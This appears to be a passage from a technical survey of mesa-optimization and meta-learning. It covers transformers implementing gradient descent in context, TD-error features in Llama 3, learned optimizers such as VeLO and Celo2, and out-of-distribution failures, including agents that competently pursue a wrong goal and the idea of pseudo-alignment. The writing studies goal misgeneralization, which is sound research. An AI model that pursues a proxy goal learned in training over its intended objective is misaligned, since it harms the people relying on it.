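The trained layer's match to gradient descent also depended on the number of training tasks. The match was almost perfect with more than about 2,000 tasks, but absent when the program repeated a small fixed set. This fits what Raventós and colleagues found, a switch from stored tasks to a general method.

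*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that the construction relies on linear regression and on tokens that already contain both an input and its target, and that practical transformers use softmax. The 2022 experiments partly support this objection. A softmax layer with a single attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) could not match a gradient step. A layer with two heads came closer, because the unwanted terms from one head nearly cancelled those from the other, but it still did not match the step.

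### An inner loss assembled from a sequence

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues moved from regression to transformers that only predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest version, each sequence starts with a random vector, and each later vector is the previous one rotated or reflected by a matrix, plus a little noise. Each sequence has its own random matrix, which the network has to work out from the sequence so far.

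The researchers' hypothesis was that the network fits a matrix $\Phi$ by lowering the loss

$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

where $s_t$ is the element at position $t$. Each element serves as an input, and the next one as its target. But every token starts out with only one element, so the network first has to put neighbouring elements together.

They looked for this pairing with *linear probes*, which are linear models trained separately to recover a quantity from a network's activations. After the first layer, a probe could recover the previous element from the current token almost perfectly, but not elements from further back. In another version, the observations showed only part of the system's state, so a good prediction needed several of them, and the probe could recover about four past elements. The first layer evidently collects as much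 of the past as the task requires.

In the layers after that, probes for the next element became more accurate with depth and with the length of the sequence. This is weak evidence by itself, since any network that predicts well must have a good prediction somewhere before its output. A second, more specific probe tested for the current element multiplied by a matrix that corrects for uneven curvature, an intermediate result in a faster version of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had worked out for deep networks. This probe also succeeded, and was more accurate in later layers. The errors of networks with three and seven layers fell with the length of the sequence almost exactly as the errors of three and seven steps of the constructed algorithm did, even though the researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the networks.

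The researchers could again compare weights directly for a single linear layer that received the elements already in pairs. The layer carried out one gradient step from a learned starting matrix, with a learned step size, so training had in effect produced a small version of MAML. In a six-layer linear network, they could also replace the 3,200 weights of each head with 16 numbers and keep nearly the same loss. Even this short formula was hard to recognize as a known algorithm, so they turned to probes.

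A mistake the networks made may be the most convincing sign of an inner loss. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks ordinary regression examples, written as one sequence of numbers or vectors, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. A network that pairs every element with the next one will also pair $y_1$ with $x_2$, although the two are unrelated. In this format, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) become 1, 2, 2, 3, which contains the false pair (2, 2), and the best-fitting slope falls from 1.6 to about 1.33. The networks learned from the examples, but less well than proper regression, and their error rose briefly before falling. A least-squares program that included the false pairs showed the same early rise. Adding a trained separator token between the examples considerably improved the networks' results. So the inner learner still fit its data competently, but the loss it minimized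 suited the training sequences and not the new task.

### Two meanings of mesa-optimization

Von Oswald and colleagues call this mechanism a mesa-optimizer, but it is debatable whether it has the search and the explicit objective that the 2019 definition requires. The construction calculates how a gradient step on $L_t$ would change the predictions, but it never calculates the value of $L_t$, and $\Phi$ never appears in the activations as a matrix. A single layer makes one adjustment without comparing it with any alternative. Deeper networks arguably fit the definition better, since they improve an answer in successive steps guided by a loss, as gradient descent does in a training program.

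The larger difference is what the network optimizes. In the 2019 paper's central examples, a mesa-optimizer chooses actions or outputs for how well they serve its objective, as the maze agent does when it heads for something red. The sequence network chooses a $\Phi$ that fits the past and outputs whatever $\Phi$ predicts, without ranking possible futures. The 2023 result is good evidence that training on prediction can produce an inner optimization process, at least on tasks like these, but little evidence about whether training produces inner goals about the world.

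### Building the solver in

If transformers use several layers to approximate a least-squares solution, a single layer that computes the solution outright should help them. It did in the synthetic tasks, where a two-layer network with one such mesa-layer was the strongest model von Oswald and colleagues tested, ahead of seven-layer transformers. But the layer had to process a sequence one step at a time, and it became numerically unstable when it gave old tokens less weight. In a language model with about 400 million parameters, it trained ten times more slowly than the version in *MesaNet* and had a perplexity about 23% higher. (*Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always hesitated between ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10.)

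*MesaNet* uses a step-by-step solver, the conjugate gradient method, which avoids both problems and runs well on parallel hardware. Von Oswald and colleagues trained language models with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, changing only the layer that moves information between positions and tuning the learning rate separately for each design. MesaNet's average perplexity over six collections of text was 13.79. Gated DeltaNet, whose layers take one gradient step per token instead of solving the whole problem, reached 13.87. Solving the whole problem therefore improved general prediction only slightly, and it requires extra computation. The standard setting used 30 solver steps per token, but stopping once the error was small enough reduced the average to about nine and worked just as well.

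The difference was larger when the models had to find information in a text. MesaNet scored 41.8% on a group of such tests and Gated DeltaNet 39.5%, but an ordinary transformer scored 52.3%. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, whereas a mesa-layer compresses them into matrices of fixed size, so it loses some details however well it solves its equations. MesaNet did better than the transformer in the first few hundred tokens of a text, and at unscrambling words when given 100 examples (10.1% against 7.0%).

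Training still determines what each of MesaNet's solvers fits. Researchers can read off that inner objective at every token, but knowing that a layer maps certain learned vectors to others does not make the purpose of the fit obvious. The fact that a built-in solver is useful does not show that an ordinary language model has one. The transformer's better recall suggests that its attention layers also do something else.

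### Temporal-difference errors in context

In reinforcement learning, one would look inside the network for a different quantity. An earlier example had an agent predict a value of 5 for its situation and then compute a target of 6.4 from the reward and the next situation's predicted value. The difference, 1.4, is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

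Here $V(s)$ is the predicted value of the current state, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. A positive error means things went better than predicted, and the learner raises $V(s)$.

A small change to the regression construction lets linear attention implement temporal-difference (TD) learning. Each token holds the state, next state and current TD error for one experience. The keys are the states and the values are the errors. The query is the state minus $\gamma$ times the next state, because changing the prediction for either state changes the error.

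Suppose state A always leads to state B without reward, and B leads to the end of the episode with a reward of 1. All predicted values start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 1. The error is then 0 at A and 1 at B. The first layer raises the value of B to 1, which changes the error at A to $0.9\times 1 - 0 = 0.9$. The second layer raises the value of A to 0.9, and both predictions are now right. Each layer passes information about the reward back by one state, so a network with few layers could not handle a long chain of states this way.

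That again shows only what is possible, but there is evidence from a real language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning tasks in its input. They analysed its activations with *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Some features closely matched TD errors, although the model had learned only to predict text. Intervening on these features also disrupted the model's estimates of TD errors and action values. This is stronger evidence than the match alone, because many other quantities, such as plain surprise at a reward, correlate with TD errors.

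Even a perfect TD learner would not have an inner objective like the one in the regression studies. TD learning bootstraps, so its target moves as it improves, and a TD update is generally not a gradient step on any fixed loss. A network could therefore learn from reward in its input by correcting errors, without representing anything it minimizes or maximizes.

### Different algorithms with the same outputs

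The example that gave 2.4 can be described as either gradient descent or kernel smoothing. The attention layer's sum counts each past target in proportion to how well its input matches the query. Statisticians call this *kernel smoothing* and describe it without mentioning gradients. For one layer that starts from a weight of 0, the two methods are the same calculation, as von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge. They differ only with more layers, when the network subtracts its current fit from the targets and continues with what is left.

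*Induction heads*, pairs of attention layers that researchers have also found in language models, are a rival explanation that makes a different prediction. The first layer adds to each token a record of the previous one. The second finds earlier places where the text matched the current token and predicts what followed there. In the regression example, an induction head using only the best match would choose $x = 2$ and predict 3, while a full least-squares fit gives 4.8.

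For the sequence tasks, the results of the 2023 study favour least squares. The first layer pairs items just as an induction head does, but the later layers behave differently. An induction head needs softmax to pick out the best match. When von Oswald and colleagues replaced a later softmax layer with a linear one trained to imitate it, the loss hardly changed if the vectors had enough dimensions, though the replacement worked less well with fewer. Close matches also become rarer as the number of dimensions grows, which makes matching a poor method, so training on these tasks would tend to favour regression. Text contains many exact repetitions, so training on it may well favour matching more.

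### Recognizing a source or inferring a new one

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy, uses a task in which exact matches are common. The data come from *Markov chains*, random sources in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of 100 probabilities. The researchers drew $K$ tables, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from them, and tested it on sequences from both the training chains and new ones.

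Here too, a network can either recognize which of the $K$ chains produced a sequence and use the transition probabilities its weights store for that chain, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence. For example, in the sequence A, B, A, C, A, B, A, state A is followed by B twice and by C once, so the next state is probably B.

To find which parts of the network were responsible, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks that inferred new chains used an induction head, which averages over everything that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Networks that recognized old chains used a different circuit, whose first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code and whose second layer averages these codes into a single *task vector*. The last part of the network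 combines this vector with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. When they moved the task vector from a sequence of one chain into a sequence of another, the network predicted according to the first chain's table. The vector appeared to encode how probable each stored chain was, as a Bayesian learner's posterior would, more than the counts of pairs.

Which circuit a network ended up with depended on how many chains it was trained on:

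| Number of training chains | What the trained network does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognizes stored chains and never learns to infer new ones |
| About 94 to 7,000 | First infers new chains, then with further training goes over to recognizing stored ones |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps inferring |

The lower boundary depends on whether the network forms the induction head before it memorizes the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different starting weights, some formed the induction head early and the rest never did. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised it about tenfold. The upper boundary seems to come from limited capacity,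 because the last part of the network can turn only so many task vectors into correct tables. This boundary is less certain because the researchers extrapolated it from how much longer the network took to return to stored chains as $K$ grew. A second method put it at about 5,000.

These two boundaries help explain the earlier disagreement over whether a network's general method lasts. That could depend on how long the network trains in the middle range and how much it can store beyond that range.

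However, networks with nearly the same outputs on old and new chains may contain quite different circuits. Gibson and colleagues also built a reduced model that contained only the recognition circuit. When they trained it on very many chains and made the task vector large enough to hold about 100 numbers, it predicted new chains nearly as well as the best possible method, so it must have been reading the probabilities from the sequence without an induction head. In a full transformer, they disabled the induction head by forcing the second layer to attend equally to all positions, and a wide enough network still learned to infer new chains. The induction head averages what followed earlier matches, while the recognition circuit compresses the sequence into a vector and decodes it. Both let a network with fixed weights learn a source it has never seen, but neither lowers a loss step by step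 or contains an optimizer under the 2019 definition.

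## What trained learners do on tasks unlike their training tasks

Bayes' rule has no step for replacing a prior that turns out to be wrong. A learner that has learned its meta-training distribution as a prior should therefore keep interpreting new data in terms of its training tasks, even when the data come from a different kind of task. One example is a predictor trained on only two kinds of coin.

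Suppose the outer loop uses only coins that land heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, equally often. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same number. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the odds are

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{h-t}$$

Now the predictor gets a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. After nine heads and one tail, the odds are already 879 to 1, and the predicted probability of heads is almost exactly 0.7. It stays there however many flips follow, because 0.7 is the closest value to 0.9 that the prior contains. Compared with a predictor that outputs 0.9, the average extra loss per flip is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

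$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116$$

in *nats*, the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms. Over 1,000 flips the total comes to about 117 nats, and it keeps growing for as long as the flips continue.

If the coin is fair, the predictor is exactly right before the first flip, when it gives heads a probability of 0.5. But the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails then wanders at random, usually further from zero. After 100 flips, there is a 76% chance that the predictor assigns a probability of more than 96% to one of its two coins, and after 10,000 flips the chance is 98%. Which coin it favours is random and changes from time to time. Whenever it is nearly certain of either coin, it loses about 0.087 nats per flip, so its predictions are worse than they were before it saw any data.

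The coin predictor with a uniform prior, described earlier, adapts to the 0.9 coin. After 90 heads in 100 flips it predicts 0.892, and over 1,000 flips it loses only about 3.2 nats in total. But on a 0.7 coin it loses about 2.8 nats over 1,000 flips, while the two-coin predictor never loses more than 0.69. An outer loop that scores predictors only on the two training coins therefore favours the two-coin predictor, even though it cannot adapt to the 0.9 coin.

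The outer objective only slightly penalizes a predictor for allowing for other coins, though. Suppose a predictor reserves 1% of its prior for the possibility of some other coin, with every bias equally likely. This adds at most 0.01 nats to its total loss on the training coins. On the 0.9 coin, the predictor switches to the general method after roughly 50 flips, and its excess loss over 1,000 flips is less than 8 nats. Other influences on training could easily outweigh a difference of 0.01 nats.

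The outer objective also doesn't closely control what a real network does here. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 gives 90 or more heads in 100 flips less than twice in a million tries, so training hardly ever scores the network's predictions after such a run. Those predictions therefore depend heavily on the network's architecture and the course of training. For example, transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues solved new regression problems once they had enough training tasks, although a predictor whose prior was limited to those tasks would have failed.

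### Four outcomes and how to recognize them

A learner can do four things on an unfamiliar task, and researchers need different measurements to recognize them:

| Outcome | Example | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Continued learning | The uniform-prior predictor on the 0.9 coin | Errors keep falling towards the lowest possible level |
| Learning confined to familiar hypotheses | The two-coin predictor on the 0.9 coin | Errors fall and then level off too high; behaviour fits a training task |
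| Collapse | The learned optimizer of 2016 on networks with ReLU | The score is about as bad as without learning, or worse, and no other goal explains the behaviour |
| Competent pursuit of the wrong goal | The maze agent that heads for red objects | The intended score is poor, but some other quantity is reliably high |

Any of these outcomes can produce a low average score, including continued learning if it is slow. Plotting the score over the course of the task shows whether the learner still improves with more experience. But if the curve levels off, the cause could be either confinement or a lack of memory. To establish confinement, one has to compare the learner's behaviour with the best response to the nearest training task, as one can with the prediction of 0.7.

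A wrong goal is harder to find because somebody has to think of the right quantity to measure. If an agent has learned to follow a guide and keeps following one that leads it astray, its reward alone will make it look as if it failed to learn. Measuring its distance from the guide would show that it had learned to follow.

### Tasks between and beyond the training tasks

Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, tested simulated robots on tasks that fell between their training tasks and on tasks outside the training range. Their agents learn *offline*, from recordings instead of by acting. A network called the context encoder turns each step of experience into ten numbers, and the policy uses the average over the steps so far to identify the kind of task. In their best method, the encoder is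 also trained to produce output that helps another network predict several steps ahead. This encourages the encoder to capture how a task works as well as what distinguishes it from the others.

Each family of robots had 20 training tasks. In one family, a simulated cheetah had to run at a given speed, with negative numbers for running backwards. Training covered speeds from −10 to −6, −2 to 2 and 6 to 10, and the test used the gaps between these ranges. In another, training covered speeds from 3 to 8 and torso lengths from 0.4 to 0.6, while the test used faster and slower speeds and longer and shorter torsos. The scores are the average returns on the first attempt at each new task:

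| Robot and what varied | Test outside the training range | Return on new tasks inside the range | Return outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | In the gaps | 706 | 756 |
| Finger, speed | In the gaps | 943 | 948 |
| Walker, speed | In the gaps | 786 | 773 |
| Cheetah, speed and length | Beyond the ends | 935 | 866 |
| Finger, speed and length | Beyond the ends | 972 | 887 |
| Walker, speed and length | Beyond the ends | 937 | 788 |

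The agents lost almost none of their return on tasks that fell in gaps within the training range, but lost between 7% and 16% on tasks beyond its ends. The loss also depended on the method, and a competing method called CSRO lost 31% of its return on the last task.

Two other task families don't fit the pattern. A hopping robot did slightly better with masses beyond its training range, perhaps because some of the new masses made hopping easier. The score of an ant robot that had to walk in a given direction dropped from 756 to 411, the largest drop. But its listed test angles, from 180 to 270 degrees to either side, are directions that training had already covered, so it's unclear what the drop measures.

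A loss of 7% to 16% is too small to be a collapse, but it could be confinement, with a cheetah running at about 8 when the task calls for 10. A plot of the cheetah's actual speed against the target speed would confirm this, which the returns alone can't do. The results also cover only first attempts, so they don't show whether the agents would have kept improving over later ones.

An agent can also fail on a new task even when it has a correct description of that task. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained driving policies in Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator with about 500 cars, and held out the most unusual fifth of the cars. One policy, the Oracle, received each car's true mass, dimensions and other properties. Another, SPARC, had to infer what it needed from its recent observations and actions.

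On familiar cars, the Oracle was the fastest policy on all three tracks. With the unusual cars, it completed 91% of its laps on one track and 85% on another, while SPARC completed 98% and 100%. On both of those tracks, a policy with no memory and no information about the car also completed more laps than the Oracle. On the third track, the Oracle and SPARC were about equal. The Oracle was given a description of each car and didn't have to infer what it was driving, so its failures must have come from how it responded to that description.

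One possible explanation is that an unusual car gave the Oracle's network input values that never occurred in training. SPARC learned to produce its own descriptions by imitating an encoder on familiar cars, so its descriptions of unusual cars may stay close to those of familiar ones. If so, SPARC would drive an unusual car much as it drives the most similar ordinary car, and this would protect it from collapse.

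New kinds of task are harder than new speeds or new cars. Nakhaei and colleagues also used Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm does tasks such as pressing buttons and opening drawers. With ten training environments, their method succeeded in 83.5% of attempts in those environments and 15.0% in five held-out ones. With 45 training environments, the figures were 58.7% and 24.0%. The additional environments may have helped, although the margins of error for the two held-out results overlap. Some of the other methods did not improve with more environments, and one fell from 5.0% to 3.3%.

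### What a bound can guarantee

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, examines how far an agent's return can drop between training tasks and test tasks. With $n$ training tasks and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected drop is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{2D(P\Vert Q)}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\varphi;M_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i I(\theta_i;M_i\mid\varphi)}{n}}\,\right]$$

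where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of training and test tasks, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, $M_i$ is training task $i$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. As before, $\varphi$ stands for the parameters that the outer loop sets, and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters after adaptation to task $i$. The *mutual information* $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

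The middle term measures how strongly the outer loop's result depends on the particular tasks it used, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The last term concerns adaptation within each task and doesn't vanish even with infinitely many tasks. The first term does not contain $n$, so adding more tasks from $P$ leaves it unchanged if the test tasks come from $Q$.

The first term also makes the guarantee weak. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound rules nothing out once $D$ reaches half a nat. Liu shows that $D$ is at most a sum of differences in starting states, in how the environment reacts to actions, and in rewards, with the last two multiplied by the number of steps. Even small differences can therefore make the bound vacuous in a long episode. The agent will not necessarily fail when this happens, and the cheetah did not fail at speeds in the gaps between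 its training speeds.

A second bound covers agents that train on a broad set of tasks and then face only a few kinds from that set. Adding training tasks of other kinds may barely improve this bound, or even make it worse. The number of training tasks alone is therefore a poor measure of how well training has prepared an agent for a particular use.

### Longer runs and larger networks

The unfamiliar tasks given to a learned optimizer usually involve larger networks and longer runs than its training tasks did. VeLO, which Luke Metz and others presented in 2022, was the largest attempt to prepare an optimizer for such tasks through broad training. It trained on thousands of tasks and used over 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one month of work by one of Google's specialized processors). *Celo2* estimates that this was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. VeLO was meant to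 work on new problems without tuning and to outperform standard optimizers such as Adam.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on a standard suite of optimizer benchmarks and disputed these claims. They found that VeLO had a critical setting that needed tuning for each problem, did not necessarily reach better final solutions than its competitors, and did not reduce the training loss faster. The Celo2 researchers reported that VeLO also failed to generalize to networks with more than 600 million parameters. When they used VeLO to train game-playing agents, the agents' returns levelled off far below those with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

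In February 2026, Celo2 got further with 4.5 hours of meta-training on a single graphics processor. Its training tasks were four small image classifiers with pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, and its longest training run had 2,000 steps. Celo2 then trained an ImageNet classifier about 30,000 times larger than those classifiers for 50,000 steps. It reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps and also beat AdamW. Celo2 stayed stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the original classifiers, and roughly matched AdamW at training game-playing agents.

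VeLO was at a disadvantage in these comparisons because it ran with its automatic settings, while for Celo2 and AdamW the researchers normally tried seven learning rates on each task and reported the best result. That difference may also help explain why Celo2 generalizes, since its designers took the choice of step size away from the learned rule.

### The structure that keeps Celo2 stable

The learned optimizer described earlier outputs a direction and a magnitude for each parameter, so it controls the length of its own steps. Celo2's network outputs only a proposed change $\Delta$. The program divides the changes for each group of parameters, such as one weight matrix, by their root mean square and then multiplies by a learning rate $\eta$ that the user supplies:

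$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_{\text{rms}}}$$

Suppose the network proposes changes of 1 and 7 for two parameters. Their root mean square is $\sqrt{(1+49)/2}=5$, so the normalized changes are 0.2 and 1.4. If an unfamiliar gradient made the network output 1,000 and 7,000 instead, the normalized changes would be the same. The network still decides how the changes compare with one another and which way each parameter moves, but it cannot make the whole step too long or too short. (The full version also applies the orthonormalization mentioned earlier, and uses AdamW for some parameters.)

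*A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) analyses when training is stable on a noisy quadratic loss, using *eigenvalues*, the factors by which errors in particular directions grow or shrink at each step. For a single parameter with curvature $h$, plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1-\eta h$ at each step, as in the earlier quadratic example. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. A step size of 0.5 is ideal for a curvature of 2, since it makes the factor zero. With a curvature of 5, the same step size gives a factor of −1.5, and after 20 steps the error is more than 3,000 times as large. A learned rule that works well on all its training tasks can therefore diverge on a new one just because the new loss is steeper.

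With normalization, the single parameter moves by exactly $\eta$ at every step, whatever the curvature. If the network gets the direction right, the parameter approaches the optimum and then keeps jumping back and forth within $\eta$ of it. It no longer diverges, but it settles only if the learning rate falls. Celo2 therefore depends on a schedule that lowers the rate, which people also supply. In the supervised learning tests, the rate rose briefly at the start and then followed a standard curve down to a low value.

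This arrangement also avoids much of the short-horizon bias described earlier. The learned rule doesn't control the learning rate, so training it on short runs can't teach it to lower the rate too early. Celo, the predecessor of Celo2, learned the schedule along with the update rule, and the Celo2 researchers attribute its failure on large tasks to this. Longer meta-training runs also help, as the gains from ELO showed.

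To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time in a simpler version of Celo2 without orthonormalization or AdamW. They then measured the validation loss of a language model with 30 million parameters:

| Change to the recipe | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.81 |
| No random rescaling of the training tasks | 4.42 |
| No normalization | 3.96 |
| Normalization added only after meta-training | 3.99 |
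| Network also outputs a magnitude for each parameter | 3.90 |
| Magnitudes averaged over each group of parameters | 4.08 |
| Hidden layers with 4 units instead of 8 | 4.13 |

Normalization helped only when the rule had also been trained with it. Rescaling had the largest effect. It multiplies the optimizee's parameters by random factors during meta-training, which widens the training distribution by exposing the rule to a wider range of gradients, without changing the rule's structure. The good result depended on both normalization and rescaling.

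Some of the smaller differences between rows may come from chance differences in meta-training. Averaging the magnitudes, a method *Celo2* attributes to Harrison and his colleagues, gave a higher loss of 4.08. But averaging multiplies all changes within a group by the same factor, which should have cancelled out if the test kept the normalization. The higher loss would then have to come from chance.

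A comparison with Muon shows how much the hand-designed parts contribute. With one scaling factor set to the same value, full Celo2 and Muon differ only in that Celo2 orthonormalizes the output of its learned rule, while Muon orthonormalizes momentum. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 finished with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but by the end its learned rule did about as well as a running average of gradients. Celo2's success on large tasks is good evidence that a learned rule can remain useful far outside its training distribution when people write the parts that control stability, but much weaker evidence that the outer loop found a general method of optimization.

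### Whether wider training solves the problem

If these failures come from a narrow prior, training on more varied tasks should help, and it often has. Random rescaling greatly helped Celo2. Lin and colleagues trained language models on five games, and the models improved from one episode to the next on two unseen games. In the two-coin example, training on coins of every bias would eliminate the problem.

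But a distribution of training tasks can vary widely in one respect and not at all in another. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a grid world where the agent has to find the square with the highest reward and stay there. They varied the arrangement of the squares and the reward on each square independently. An RL²-type agent did better on new tasks when they added either arrangements or reward functions to its training, but it needed many of both to close the gap between training and test performance.

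Next they trained agents on 10,000 variations of a simulated walking robot, with different bodies, joints and ground friction, but always with a reward for walking. They then tested the agents on new bodies with different rewards. An ordinary meta-trained agent failed to follow the reward when it was for walking backwards, crouching, or walking in a crouch. Training on a million more bodies with the same reward would not have fixed this. In Bayesian terms, training had given a reward for walking a prior probability of 1, which no amount of evidence can lower.

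Grigsby and colleagues had more success with a hybrid agent, MetaBFM, which can use a hand-written rule to infer the objective. During training, one part of the agent learns a list of features $u(s)$ for each state $s$, without using rewards. It also learns a policy for each of many possible weightings $w$ of those features. At test time, the program fits the weights to the states $s_i$ and rewards $r_i$ that the agent has encountered:

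$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\sum_i\big(r_i-w\cdot u(s_i)\big)^2$$

The agent then follows the policy for $\hat w$. If the robot earns more reward when it crouches, the fit gives more weight to features associated with crouching, even though no training reward favoured those features.

With this rule, the robot adapted to all three new objectives and kept improving well past the two episodes per task it had in training. In another experiment, the agent had to reach a hidden goal in the wind, and none of its training goals were in one quarter of the area. When the goal was in that quarter, the agent kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although training had allowed only three. This is continued learning in the sense used above, and agents like RL² rarely show it so far beyond their training horizon. As with Celo2, people had replaced one of the trained network's decisions with a hand-written rule.

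On the original walking task, the written rule did noticeably worse than ordinary meta-training, much as the uniform-prior predictor does worse on the training coins. MetaBFM can avoid this drop in performance by switching to its ordinary reward-following mode, but someone has to choose the mode. The rule also needs features and policies that suit the new task. On Meta-World's five held-out tasks, the agent failed in both modes. When Grigsby and colleagues added a simpler objective, moving to a hidden target within the area the agent had explored, the written rule worked across all 50 environments, while the reward-following mode stayed near chance.

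Wider training helps learners handle the kinds of variation that designers think to include, and new tasks that combine them. It does little to prepare them for a change in a feature that was the same in every training task, and designers may not notice such a feature until it changes. VeLO was trained on thousands of tasks but was still unreliable on much larger networks, and the walking robots trained with 10,000 bodies did not learn that a reward could be for something other than walking.

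The walking experiment also shows that it can be hard to tell which of the four outcomes has occurred, because a robot that fell over and one that walked well despite the new reward could both score badly at crouching. To tell them apart, one would also have to measure how well each robot walked.

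## What a trained learner pursues

What a learner pursues depends partly on where its inner objective comes from. In experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, walking robots received their reward as an input, but an ordinary meta-trained agent failed to follow that reward when it was given for crouching instead of walking.

Some inner loops get their objective from the input. A learned optimizer receives gradients of the loss the user chose, and MetaBFM, the alternative for robots, fits a description of the task to the rewards it receives. If the user changes the loss or the reward, the inner objective changes too.

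An outer loop can also learn the inner objective, as with the targets that DiscoRL's meta-network constructs for its agents.

RL² has neither arrangement. Its designers built a network that turns a history into an action, and they gave it no separate objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that training may still produce internal representations in such a policy that function as a goal.

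### The best reward for a limited learner

An outer loop that can choose the inner objective will not necessarily choose its own. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto explored this in 2009 with the *optimal rewards framework*, which separates two quantities that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. *Fitness* is the designer's measure of how well the agent has done over its whole life, while *reward* is the number the agent learns from. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness, given how this particular agent learns:

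$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $M$ is an environment, $h$ is the whole history of an agent that learns in $M$ from the reward $r$, and $F$ is fitness.

An agent with perfect foresight could take fitness as its reward, but a limited agent may do better with a different reward. Suppose a simulated animal lives for ten steps and, because it cannot look ahead, always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. At each step it can eat grass, which adds 0.1 to its fitness, pick up a stone, which adds nothing, or use up a stone to crack a nut, which adds 1. If its reward equals its fitness, it never picks up a stone, so it eats grass ten times and ends with a fitness of 1. If picking up a stone also earns a reward of 0.5, it alternates between stones and nuts and ends with a fitness of 5. The animal does better when it is rewarded for picking up stones,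 even though stones add nothing to fitness by themselves.

In a place without nuts, an animal that likes stones picks them up for all ten steps and ends with a fitness of 0, while an animal whose reward equalled its fitness would eat grass and reach 1. This is pseudo-alignment, and it arises even though the outer loop has worked well. More thorough training in places with nuts would not remove the liking for stones, because that liking raises fitness there.

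Singh, Lewis and Barto looked for good rewards by exhaustive search. According to *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019), this limited them to simple reward functions, such as a preference for certain objects. Much earlier, in a 1991 artificial-life simulation, David Ackley and Michael Littman had used evolution to produce the inner criterion. Each simulated creature inherited a fixed network that rated its situation, and learned during its life to act in ways that raised the rating. Survival and reproduction determined which rating networks reached the next generation.

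The case for a separate inner reward is stronger when the outer reward is sparse. If an agent gets a score only at the end of a long task, most of its actions bring no feedback and it learns slowly. An inner reward for intermediate steps gives it feedback much more often, so an outer loop that finds such a reward produces faster learners. Hunger and pain may exist for a similar reason, since an animal that learned only from having offspring would learn very little.

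This argument explains why a denser reward would be useful once the outer loop had found it. But the outer loop has to find that reward using the same sparse scores, even if it can spread the search over many lifetimes. It could instead train an agent with a memory to explore well, as in RL², without any inner reward.

### Learned rewards in grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with gradients. In their method, an agent's lifetime consists of many episodes. A recurrent network with parameters $\varphi$ takes as input the agent's history over that lifetime, including the real rewards, and outputs an *intrinsic reward* at each step. The agent starts with a random policy and improves it by ordinary reinforcement learning on the intrinsic reward alone. The outer loop adjusts $\varphi$ to raise the total real reward over the lifetime, then gives the same reward network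 to a new agent with a new random policy. The method truncates the outer gradient after a fixed number of policy updates and uses another trained network to estimate the rewards still to come.

In one grid world, three objects have values that stay fixed within a lifetime. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. Always choosing C brings 0.25 per episode on average. Trying A and C once each and then keeping to the better one brings about 0.40 per episode from then on. The learned reward led new agents to follow nearly this strategy. It encouraged them to try A and C in the first episodes and then return to the better one, and it discouraged B throughout. If B were worth 1 in some new lifetime, the learned reward would probably still keep agents from trying it and discovering its value.

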